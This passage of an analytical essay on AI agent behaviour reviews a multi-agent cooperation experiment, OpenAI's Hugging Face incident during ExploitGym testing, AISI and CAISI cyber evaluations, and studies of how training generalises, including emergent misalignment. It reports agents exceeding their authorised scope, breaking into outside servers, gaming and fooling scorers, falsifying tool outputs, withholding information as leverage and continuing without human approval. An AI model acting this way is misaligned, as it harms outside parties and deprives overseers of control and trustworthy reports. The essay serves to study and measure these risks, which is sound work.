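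o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash failed in opposite ways. With automated replies, o3 got almost everything done, so it was able to request information and complete tasks. Automated requests didn't help it, which suggests that the problem lay in how it responded to other agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly tripled its output with automated requests, but did no better than usual with automated replies. It shared readily when others asked, and was bad at asking.

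o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash show that a model can do well on either measure while doing badly on the other. Someone who saw only the first column would find both models poor at teamwork and might expect the same remedy to work for both. Across the eight models, the two measures correlate at only −0.17, though the interval is again very wide.

The cooperation scores also divide by company, with OpenAI's four models scoring lowest. If company made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 70. Patterns like this are easy to find after the fact, and the panel is small, so this one is weak evidence on its own. But it resembles the differences between developers in Affonso's games.

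The decomposition is imperfect, because two models did much worse when the software made requests for them. o3-mini dropped from 50.4 to 17.2 per cent, and GPT-5 mini from 38.6 to 18.6. Perfect requests should not reduce a group's performance, since the agents can reply exactly as they did before. Something about the automated requests must have changed the agents' behaviour.

The agents may have had too many messages to handle. Helping doesn't reduce an agent's revenue, but the model still has to write out the recipient, name and value of each piece it sends. The software contacts every holder of a missing piece in every round, so the number of requests grows as copies spread. For o3-mini, messages per finished task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. A model that overlooks some requests in a long list will get a low cooperation score even if it's willing to help.

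o3-mini also became worse at submitting tasks for which it already had all the pieces. That can't be a case of withholding information from others, and it costs the agent money. So o3-mini's 17.2 per cent isn't a pure measure of willingness. This matters for the comparison between the two OpenAI models, because o3-mini's lead over o3 almost disappears on the measure that is supposed to isolate cooperation. The large gap in normal play is therefore poor evidence that the more capable model is less willing to help.

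### What the agents wrote about sharing

Each agent also wrote a private note every round to explain its strategy. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, using it as leverage, or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out ambiguous phrases such as "wait for", which could just mean that the agent expected a reply.

Such phrases appeared in 39.3 per cent of o3's notes, 8.1 per cent of GPT-5 mini's, and none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. In one note, o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the experiment had no market and the agent could have shared the information without losing it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes more often described answering other agents' requests first to build goodwill.

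The researchers take this as confirmation that the cooperation failures were deliberate, but acknowledge that the notes may rationalise choices instead of determining them. This is a real concern because a model that follows the response format in the paper's appendix lists its actions before it writes the note, although the paper describes the notes as reasoning that comes before the actions. The notes could still affect later rounds, because each agent sees its own earlier notes.

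Keyword matching also adds some error. A search for "leverage" will count a note that says the agent should leverage the public directory, and will miss an agent that describes refusing to share without using that word. These errors probably don't explain the gap between 39 per cent and zero, but they make the exact figure uncertain.

The notes are much better evidence that o3 deliberately held back than that o3-mini did. Only 0.1 per cent of o3-mini's notes contained phrases about withholding or leverage, even though it completed just 27 tasks per run in the runs analysed.

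### Explicit steps, a bonus and less information

Yadav and colleagues then tried three changes to normal play:

- Explicit steps: the prompt tells agents to request all the information they need, send information to those who request it, and submit tasks as soon as they can.
- A sharing bonus: an agent earns $1,000, a tenth of the value of a task, for each piece it sends.
- Less information: agents no longer see the others' revenue, the public system messages or their own earlier notes.

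The table shows the average number of tasks completed per run.

| Model | No change | Explicit steps | Sharing bonus | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4 | 62.8 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| o3-mini | 102.8 | 128.8 | 123.0 | 133.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 78.7 | 156.8 | 137.3 | 117.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.8 | 19.4 | 14.2 | 25.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93.5 | 166.4 | 137.3 | 118.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62.2 | 75.0 | 68.2 | 64.4 |
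| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132.0 | 139.8 | 125.8 | 112.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161.0 | 164.8 | 162.8 | 161.8 |

The bonus raised o3's output by 190.7 per cent, and the explicit steps raised it by 82.6 per cent. The gain from the bonus is large in percentage terms partly because o3 started low. Even with the bonus, o3 reached only about half of the ceiling, and it gained fewer tasks (66) than GPT-5 mini gained from the explicit steps (78).

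According to the researchers, explicit steps help models that lack competence, and the bonus helps models that are unwilling to share. The explanation of the bonus fits o3, but the explanation of the explicit steps fits the results less well. Gemini 2.5 Flash had one of the lowest competence scores, yet it gained only 13 tasks from the explicit steps, with overlapping margins of error. GPT-5 mini gained the most of any model, despite having the highest competence score. Perhaps it already knew how to do each step but hadn't concluded from a general instruction to cooperate that it should answer every request.

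It's also hard to say how the bonus worked. We would expect o3's gain if it had been focused on its own revenue rather than the group's, because the bonus gives a selfish agent a reason to share. But a model could also take the bonus as a sign that the task's designers want it to share. And if the agents counted the bonus as part of the group's revenue, even an agent that faithfully followed the original instruction would have had a further reason to send pieces.

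The bonus should mainly affect whether agents reply. With the bonus, o3's response rate rose from 60.1 to 68.6 per cent, but its score for submitting tasks once it had all the pieces rose much more, from 44.6 to 77.4 per cent. With the explicit steps, the submission score rose to 73.3 per cent, while the response rate fell slightly. So both changes seem to have done more than overcome a reluctance to share.

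The response rate is a rough measure, because several agents may hold the same piece and only one needs to send it. With the explicit steps, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 both answered about 57 per cent of requests, but DeepSeek-R1 completed well over twice as many tasks as o3.

Reducing the information that agents saw had mixed effects. If o3 had been withholding mainly to outearn the others, hiding their revenue should have raised its average a lot, but the average rose by only eight tasks, which is within the margin of error. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell by 20 tasks, though the margins overlap. Since this change removed three kinds of information at once, the experiment can't show which mattered.

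### Changing cooperation without changing the model

These interventions are better evidence of whether cooperation can change independently of capability than the correlation across eight models, because they compare each model with itself. Changing the rules or the prompt nearly tripled o3's output and doubled GPT-5 mini's, without any training. A company that deploys either model could therefore get much more cooperation from it without making it more or less capable.

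That is a fairly weak kind of separability. The bonus makes cooperation profitable, and the explicit steps spell out what it requires. Neither shows that the model has become more inclined to help without a bonus or detailed directions. To achieve that, a developer would probably have to change the model's training, and would then need to check whether its coding or its resistance to attack had changed too.

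The experiment also can't separate cooperation from instruction-following. The prompt instructs the agents to cooperate, so an agent that withholds information fails at both. One remedy would be to run the same game with three prompts: one with the goal of maximising the group's revenue, one with the goal of maximising the agent's own revenue, and one with no goal. A model that shared just as much information under all three would be cooperative by default. If it shared only under the group-revenue prompt, its cooperation in the original game would be better described as instruction-following.

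### Related tests of newer models

Nobody appears to have published a repeat of this experiment with models from 2026. Several newer studies of related behaviour suggest that stronger models are usually better at working together when they are willing to cooperate.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, gave two agents different halves of the information needed to solve a puzzle. They compared the pair's score with that of a single copy of the model that had all the information:

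collaboration tax = score alone with all the information − score of the pair

One study tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on 32 kinds of puzzle. The weakest models lost about half of their solo performance when working in pairs, and the loss shrank steadily as models became more capable. Pairs often failed because an agent invented facts that neither of them had, or didn't ask its partner for missing information. Adding four instructions to the prompt to avoid these and similar mistakes recovered about 38 per cent of the loss.

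This is consistent with the results for o3. The two agents in a pair produce one answer and get one score, so neither has separate earnings. The puzzles therefore mostly test collaboration skills, and o3 also did very well in the condition that tested its skill at requesting information and submitting tasks.

*MECoBench* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical environments, also found that models that do well alone tend to do well in pairs. One exception was InternVL3.5, an open model that did well alone but struggled to cooperate. The other models tested include GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

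Sometimes a group benefits from a habit that has little to do with skill or willingness to help. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), agents could save intermediate results in a store that the prompt described as for their own convenience, and nobody told them that another agent could read it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano saved a usable result every time, while the newer Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 9 of 50 runs and Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. Across the nine models tested, how often a model saved results didn't follow its company's ranking of models from small to large.

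All four models tested for reading used a partner's result when one was there, so the groups differed mainly in whether an agent had left one to find. The agents didn't know they had partners, so saving a result wasn't an attempt to cooperate. But a company that replaced Haiku 4.5 with Sonnet 5 in such a system could lose useful sharing between its agents, even if the new model was better at every task and no less willing to help.

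## Unauthorised actions by more capable agents

In the simulated company, some of OpenAI's models held back information that the prompt told them to share. By contrast, during a test of their cyber skills in July 2026, other OpenAI agents shared discoveries with hundreds of agents although nobody had asked them to work together. They then used those discoveries to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

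OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited vulnerabilities and acted against the goals of their assigned tasks. The agents therefore cooperated, found vulnerabilities and failed to follow instructions in the same episode. It is harder to establish whether such episodes are becoming more common as models improve.

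### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, the benchmark for exploit development, on tens of thousands of agents at once. Each agent had to attack a target program through one specified vulnerability and was told not to use any other route. OpenAI had switched off its usual safeguards to measure the models' full skill, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from each other and from the internet.

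*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the events from the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of these agents joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

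The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used internally, and further flaws in Hugging Face's systems, although finding new vulnerabilities wasn't part of their task. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. So these agents looked for flaws without being asked to, at least during a test about hacking.

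Many of the agents had concluded that their task was impossible but still tried to get a passing score. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answer without solving the task. They expected the automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the answer, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the agents could have passed with their first cheat, without the break-in.

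The two reports differ on the agents' main motive. OpenAI describes a search for solutions to the test, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. About 60 mainly wanted information about the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The two motives overlapped, however, with 97 of the agents showing some interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or transcripts, so the reports disagree less than they first appear to. A language model classified the motives, and the investigators had no time to check its classifications in detail.

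### Cooperation between the agents

The agents mostly shared what they found even when it didn't help with their own tasks. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that took from the board while leaving the shared work to others. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own attempt, because the results would help the rest. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active.

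The agents also developed rules for managing shared resources, including holds and vetoes, but these rules worked unevenly. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied.

This looks far more cooperative than the behaviour of o3 in the simulated company, but many of the agents that volunteered for risky experiments had little to lose, because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway. Before agreeing, one wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Most of the agents were also copies of one model, and a general way to fool the scorer would have helped all of them. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample gave helping others as a reason for joining the attack.

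OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this habit spread to improvised channels. If that's right, training for a useful kind of cooperation contributed to a harmful one. The agents acted for the joint benefit of a group that didn't include OpenAI or Hugging Face.

Cooperation also made the agents' cyber skill more effective. Suppose that a lone agent has a probability p of finding a certain flaw. If n agents search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is

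1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.5 per cent and n at 700, the chance that at least one agent finds the flaw is 97 per cent. If that agent tells the others, all 700 can use it. These figures are invented, and real agents don't search independently, but they show how a group can do something its members would almost never manage alone. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running single agent probably couldn't have reached. Testing agents one at a time would underestimate what such a group can do.

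### Limits that the agents recognised

The agents don't seem to have misunderstood what they were authorised to do. They often wrote that their actions were unintended, and one noted that the user had authorised only the target server. In the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues checked for this, they found no agent that had concluded the attack was part of its task.

A few agents held back. One called the activity malicious and decided to avoid it, and another kept its access to Hugging Face but avoided actions that could have shut down running machines. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined in.

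Participation was about 20 per cent until one agent confirmed a way in, then rose within hours. The models didn't change during those hours, so training can't explain the rise. A successful attack had become much easier to join, and the agents could see others joining. The same models would have looked much more restrained in a test that measured participation just before the discovery.

Obedience may also have contributed. The agents sent each other requests and assignments, which Wijk and colleagues suggest they may have taken as instructions. In the sample of 100, 25 agents joined at least partly because of an assignment or a division of labour. Treating these messages as instructions resembles the confusion behind prompt injection, because a message from another agent has no more authority than text on a web page. An agent can follow its peers' instructions too readily and still break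 its operator's.

### Difficulty, effort and system prompts

Impossible tasks seem to have been a major cause. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These make up 22 per cent of the benchmark, but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The rates at which the two kinds of task came up therefore differ by a factor of

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

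Tasks that no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as tasks that at least one model had solved. Agents that could finish their work by permitted means apparently had little reason to look for unauthorised ones.

OpenAI also found that agents took part in the message board more often when it let them reason for longer. Longer reasoning might make a model more willing to break rules, but a longer run also gives it more time to get stuck and more chances to find the board.

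The strongest evidence that this behaviour can be separated from cyber skill comes from a test OpenAI designed after the incident, which measures how often a model compromises systems outside its scope while working on ExploitGym. The rate could fall to less than 1 per cent of its baseline when the model ran with the system prompt and surrounding software from OpenAI's Codex product. The system prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions.

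A hundredfold reduction without retraining would be impressive, though OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show which change mattered. Establishing separability would also require checking that the model still solved as many tasks by permitted means. The result does suggest that the incident is a poor guide to how OpenAI's products normally behave, because customers don't usually get the bare version of the model that was involved.

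### Tests by the AI Security Institute

AISI has found similar behaviour in other settings. In September 2026, it published simulated tests in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for the attacks, and the cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity, were off.

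Astra probably completes such attacks more often than Sol in this simulation. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest number that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Two models with the same underlying rate would differ by that much less than 1 per cent of the time. However, the comparison covers only one scenario and two models.

Earlier, in July 2026, AISI ran one cyber challenge 122 times across several models, with access to the live internet. AISI found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

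As OpenAI points out, the instructions didn't specify how the agents could use the internet, so this isn't clear evidence of disobedience. AISI itself urges readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", because its test design partly enabled the behaviour (Civil Service World, *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*). The split between the two models also counts actions rather than runs, and one persistent agent can take several actions in a single run.

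Cheating on tests is a milder way of exceeding instructions. Also in July, AISI reported that all five of the OpenAI and Anthropic models it examined had tried to cheat in cyber evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cheating. In the most striking case, AISI had accidentally made the task impossible, and the model tried to reach the test's own infrastructure from an outside service. The worst behaviour at OpenAI also followed an impossible task.

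The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also found that agents can use their tools to cheat in evaluations. The behaviour therefore isn't limited to one company or testing body, but this doesn't show that it is increasing.

OpenAI shelved the October release of Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This suggests that the problem persisted in the next model, though the decision doesn't show how often the model overstepped or whether it did so more than Astra.

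### Evidence that newer models overstep less

In an April 2026 study of coding agents, however, the exploitation rate fell from 9.2 per cent to zero across successive models. This is evidence that more capable models don't inevitably break more rules. Developers may have trained the later models to avoid exploits, which would support separability, but comparing successive releases can't confirm the cause.

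A rate of zero also needs a margin of error. If a model does something in none of n independent runs, the 95 per cent upper limit on its true rate is about

3/n

With 300 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. That would be a large improvement on 9.2 per cent, but a company that started 50,000 such runs could expect up to 500 violations. Rare behaviour matters more when companies run many agents, and at OpenAI only one of the agents needed to find a way in.

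Accounts of GPT-6 Astra also differ. OpenAI calls the model "significantly more robust" in the same document that reports a large increase in its cyber skill. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* objects that the launch announcement presents Astra as far better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol and leaves out less flattering results from independent tests. Socket sells security products, so it has some interest in alarming findings, but the test results appear in OpenAI's own system card. Both accounts could be right, since a model may resist manipulation better and also take more unrequested actions.

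### Why incidents can't give a rate

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major AI companies. It is tempting to plot incidents like these by date and read off a trend. But the number on record depends on at least three quantities:

recorded incidents ≈ N × r × d

Here N is the number of runs, r is the share of runs in which an agent oversteps, and d is the share of those cases that someone notices and publishes. If a company has ten times as many runs as the year before and d triples, there will be 30 times as many published incidents even if r stays the same.

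The count of known incidents can rise because of better detection, without any change in how the models behave. OpenAI's agents had been using improvised message boards since May, and a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity on 27 June, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced it. It later found more cases by searching old training records.

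The agents can also interfere with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool outputs in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the cases they found were small tests, and the falsification seemed aimed at fooling the scorer rather than people. More thorough falsification would be harder to detect.

There is no useful attack rate even for the Hugging Face incident alone. Of the 1,200 agents on the board, 700 were attackers, but that share isn't a useful rate because the investigators selected transcripts of agents that had used the board. If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, those 1,200 were at most 6 per cent of them. Most of the others may have had solvable tasks or never come across the board.

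Nor did the 1,200 agents make independent decisions. If the decisions of any two agents in a group have a correlation of ρ, then n agents carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With n at 1,200 and a ρ of only 0.1, that is about ten. The agents read each other's messages and mostly ran on the same model, so the true ρ may well have been higher. For estimating how often agents attack outside systems, the incident is closer to one observation than to 700.

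Incidents are still good evidence that something can happen. Before July 2026, people could doubt that hundreds of agents would organise an attack without human direction. To learn how often such things happen, researchers need planned tests with a known number of runs, such as AISI's simulations.

### More skill with the same tendency

A planned test can show that violations have increased without showing that a model has become more inclined to break rules. Suppose that a model looks for a forbidden route only when it can't finish its task by permitted means. Let q be the probability that it finishes by permitted means, t the probability that it otherwise tries something forbidden, and s the probability that the attempt succeeds. Then

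P(completed violation) = (1 − q) × t × s

An older model might have q = 0.5, t = 0.2 and s = 0.1, which gives a rate of 1 per cent. A newer model with the same t might solve more tasks properly (q = 0.7) but succeed in a much larger share of its forbidden attempts (s = 0.6). Its rate would be 3.6 per cent, although it is no more likely to try cheating when it gets stuck.

Skill can also reduce violations. If q rises to 0.95, the newer model's violation rate drops to 0.6 per cent, because it rarely gets stuck. Better models should therefore overstep less on tasks that they learn to solve, and perhaps more on tasks that nobody can solve. Many of ExploitGym's tasks may be impossible, in which case models will have many opportunities to cheat on them however good they become.

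AISI's figures for Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with both models being equally likely to attempt an attack. If each did so in 35 per cent of runs, and Sol completed 18 per cent of its attempts and Astra 83 per cent, they would complete attacks in 6.3 and about 29 per cent of runs respectively. But the same rates would also fit two equally skilled models, one of which tried 4.6 times as often. Socket reports that Astra sometimes asked for permission, received no human approval and continued anyway. Continuing without approval reflects a tendency rather than a skill, but the report doesn't show that Sol would have waited.

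Testers could distinguish the two explanations by counting attempts as well as completed attacks. They could also include forbidden actions that both models could always complete, such as opening an off-limits file. If Astra still took these actions several times as often as Sol, greater skill at carrying out attacks couldn't explain the difference.

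## What training on one behaviour does to others

Even if a test showed that a new model is more inclined to break its limits than the old one, it wouldn't reveal which part of the training was responsible. A training experiment can, if researchers also test a matched baseline, a copy of the model that gets the same amount of training without the ingredient in question. On any test,

effect of the ingredient = score with it − score without it

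Suppose a model scores 50 on a test of honesty, and 60 after a month of training that includes some new examples. If a matched baseline, trained the same way but without those examples, reaches 57 in the same month, the examples account for only three of the ten points gained.

The two copies also share a developer, a size and a release date, all of which vary between the models in a cross-model correlation. Most of the training interventions described earlier had no matched baseline.

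### Training on beneficial traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI ran a matched experiment to test whether good behaviour generalises. They chose 15 traits to encourage, including truthfulness, fairness, planning for what could go wrong, and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown). A language model wrote conversations that called for these traits in twelve fields, such as medicine, law and engineering, along with criteria for a good answer.

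The researchers then replaced 5 per cent of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and rewarded beneficial behaviour in them. They trained the baseline on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computing.

As expected, the trained model scored higher than the baseline on new conversations of the same kind (0.607 against 0.406). It also did better on 44 of 53 evaluations that others had built independently or that OpenAI already used, on subjects such as deception, reward hacking and health. The average change across all 53 was +9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and 3 regressions were statistically significant.

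Some of these evaluations might resemble the training conversations, so the researchers trained another model using only health conversations for the 5 per cent and tested it on other subjects. Higher scores are better throughout.

| Test | Baseline | Health-only training |
|---|---|---|
| General misalignment | 0.840 | 0.877 |
| Questions about alignment | 0.940 | 0.983 |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 0.595 | 0.663 |
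| Resisting reward hacking on impossible coding tasks | 0.136 | 0.400 |

The gain in the first row could be chance (p = 0.27), but the other three are significant. The health-only model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations and got significantly worse on one. Medical conversations probably don't teach a model anything specific about cheating on programming tasks, so these results are good evidence that a tendency carried over from one field to another.

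The most relevant control for instruction-following used the full set of conversations but rewarded the model for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model showed no significant gain over the baseline on any of ten representative tests of alignment and health, whereas the model rewarded for beneficial traits gained significantly on seven. So extra training on instruction-following didn't noticeably improve the other good behaviours. A small effect is still possible, and the usual RL data may already contain so much instruction-following that another 5 per cent adds little.

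Training the model on beneficial traits didn't measurably reduce its instruction-following. It scored 17.6 per cent on OpenAI's test, compared with 16.4 per cent for the baseline, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −3.5 to +5.9 percentage points.

### Reasons to discount some of the gain

The trained model also became more capable, scoring 4.7 points higher on GPQA Diamond and 30.5 rather than 23.4 per cent on SWE-bench Pro. Jagadeesh and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that the training did not reduce capability. But Ren and colleagues showed that capability can by itself raise a safety score, so some of the 9.1 points may reflect greater capability.

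Refusals also rose after training, from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the alignment tests and from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent in everyday chats. To see whether this explained the gains, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model refused. The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average.

But seven of those 20 tests measure the traits the model was trained on. The average gain on the other 13 is about 0.06. With refusals excluded, the difference on the tests of scheming and of deception in written reasoning is practically zero (+0.002 and −0.003), so the model's gains there may come mostly from refusing. The comparison isn't exact, because excluding every refusal probably excludes the hardest cases.

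The result for reward hacking also depends on the measure. Among cases without refusals, the model trained on all fields scored 0.364 on the impossible coding tasks, and the baseline scored 0.145. But in a test of whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour, which also used impossible coding tasks, the two models misbehaved about equally often, at 49.7 and 47.3 per cent.

OpenAI was testing its own method, partly with internal evaluations that outsiders can't repeat. The margins of error account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs. On the 16 evaluations that use data from real conversations, the average gain was 3.6 points, which may be a better guide to what users would notice.

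### How weak correlations fit with broad transfer

Before the training experiment, Jagadeesh and colleagues scored 13 OpenAI models, from o3 to GPT-5.5, on 33 alignment evaluations and measured how the scores correlated. The average Spearman correlation between two evaluations was 0.107, or 0.063 after adjusting for capability. By comparison, the median correlation between Epoch AI's capability benchmarks was 0.73. Even scores on two tests of reward hacking, EvilGenie and School of Reward Hacks, weren't closely correlated.

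The correlations are stronger than chance alone would produce. When the researchers shuffled each evaluation's scores among the models, the average correlation stayed between −0.019 and 0.029 in 95 per cent of shuffles. The first principal component explained 28.2 per cent of the variance, compared with 15.3 to 20.8 per cent for shuffled scores. Still, someone who saw only these figures would expect training on one good behaviour to do little for the others.

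A simple model shows why that expectation can be wrong. Suppose that a model's score on any alignment test is the sum of a tendency T that all the tests share and a part u that is specific to the test:

score = T + u

The correlation between two tests is then

var(T) / (var(T) + var(u))

If T has a standard deviation of 3 points across existing models and u has one of 9 points, the correlation is 9/(9 + 81), or 0.10. I invented these numbers to resemble OpenAI's results. If a developer then raises T by 9 points, every score rises by 9 points, even though the tests barely correlate. The correlation is low because existing models happen to have similar values of T, and it doesn't show how far training could move T.

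The improvements could also have occurred without any shared tendency. The researchers rewarded 15 traits at once, and each may have improved the few tests that depend on it. The health-only run doesn't settle this, because it limited the conversations to health without narrowing the kinds of behaviour rewarded. Rewarding only truthfulness and then testing for fairness and corrigibility would be more informative.

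### Insecure code and emergent misalignment

Bad behaviour can spread as well. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on a small dataset of 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

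How often emergent misalignment occurs depends on the questions asked. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

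*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes two control groups of models that did not show the effect. One learned from secure code, and the other from insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The second group's code was nearly the same as in the main experiment, so the flaws alone can't be the cause. The implied intent was different, because an assistant that adds a flaw to a user's program without warning is acting against the user, while one that supplies a flawed example for a security course is helping.

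For vulnerability-finding, this suggests that a developer could train a model on large amounts of flawed code, openly presented as flawed, without making it malicious in general. But labelling the flaws may not protect every model. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the educational versions did no better than the versions trained on insecure code. They gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for the insecure versions. All these rates are low, and they come from one model in a single author's preprint.

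### A change of persona or ordinary generalisation

A popular explanation is that the model already contains a representation of a malicious or reckless speaker, and that narrow training strengthens it. To look for this representation, Nadaf gave the model the same text twice before fine-tuning, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one, and recorded the directions in which its internal activity differed. Blocking those directions throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect.

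The model avoided the side effects, but it also failed to learn the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning was supposed to teach, so this did not separate the two.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona explanation. They argue that misalignment spreads like anything else that a model learns, mostly to prompts that resemble the training data. They measured resemblance inside the original model, before any harmful training. If h is the model's internal activity on a prompt and c the average activity on the training prompts, the distance is

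d = 1 − (h · c) / (|h| |c|)

Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, models gave less malicious answers to prompts further from the training data, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.73. The researchers averaged the answers over groups of up to 20 prompts, which makes the pattern look less noisy than it would for single prompts. They also kept only prompts that allow a malicious answer.

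The format of the data also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as code, or insecure code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. If training had changed the model's whole character, the format should have mattered less. Both accounts may be partly right, since a model could have a representation of a reckless speaker that some prompts activate more than others. Developers checking a fine-tuned model for side effects would do well to start with prompts that resemble the training data.

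### Which behaviours change, and which don't

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single rate of bad answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately in eight open models, each fine-tuned on 13 harmful datasets. They excluded test questions on the same subject as the training data. For each behaviour, they calculated

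shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model misbehaves every time. The division can make a change look large. Gemma 4 31B had a shift of 0.425 for deception, but it was already deceptive in about 70 per cent of the original tests, so the rate rose by only about 13 points.

Twelve of the datasets had a matched control with the same prompts but good answers. On the four behaviours, including hallucination, where wrong answers might only reflect lost knowledge, the harmful datasets produced an average shift of 0.261 and the controls produced one of −0.023. Fine-tuning itself is therefore unlikely to have caused the larger shift.

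The pattern of misbehaviour varied a lot. Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B had similar average shifts (0.217 and 0.197), but Gemma became much more deceptive (0.583) and hardly more sycophantic (0.005), while Qwen's shifts were 0.334 for deception and 0.173 for sycophancy. Insecure code, the original dataset, produced a rate of zero on the eight standard questions when averaged over the models, but a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. So kinds of misbehaviour that one might expect to increase together are partly separable.

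Instruction-following barely changed, with the models' average IFEval score shifting by between −3.6 and +1.8 points depending on the dataset. A model can therefore become considerably more deceptive and still put its answer in the required format. However, IFEval tests only simple instructions, so these models might have become worse at staying within their authorised scope without this affecting their scores.

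The least affected model, Qwen3.8-27B, shifted by 0.001 on average. Robustness may explain little of this, because the fine-tuning method did not change an important part of 48 of the model's 64 layers. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some differences between models may not recur if the training is repeated.

OpenAI's experiment gives some evidence that earlier training can limit the damage. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their beneficial-trait model on bad medical advice. Its score on a general misalignment test fell by 0.08, while the score of a model that had not yet gone through RL fell by 0.36. This comparison had no matched baseline, so any long period of RL might have had the same effect. They did use a matched baseline in a test with prompts. When a prompt told the models to play a bad medical adviser, the baseline's average score on health tests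 dropped from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trained model's dropped from 0.455 to 0.336. Both models responded about equally to a prompt for a careful adviser, so the trained model's smaller drop wasn't simply because it had stopped following directions.

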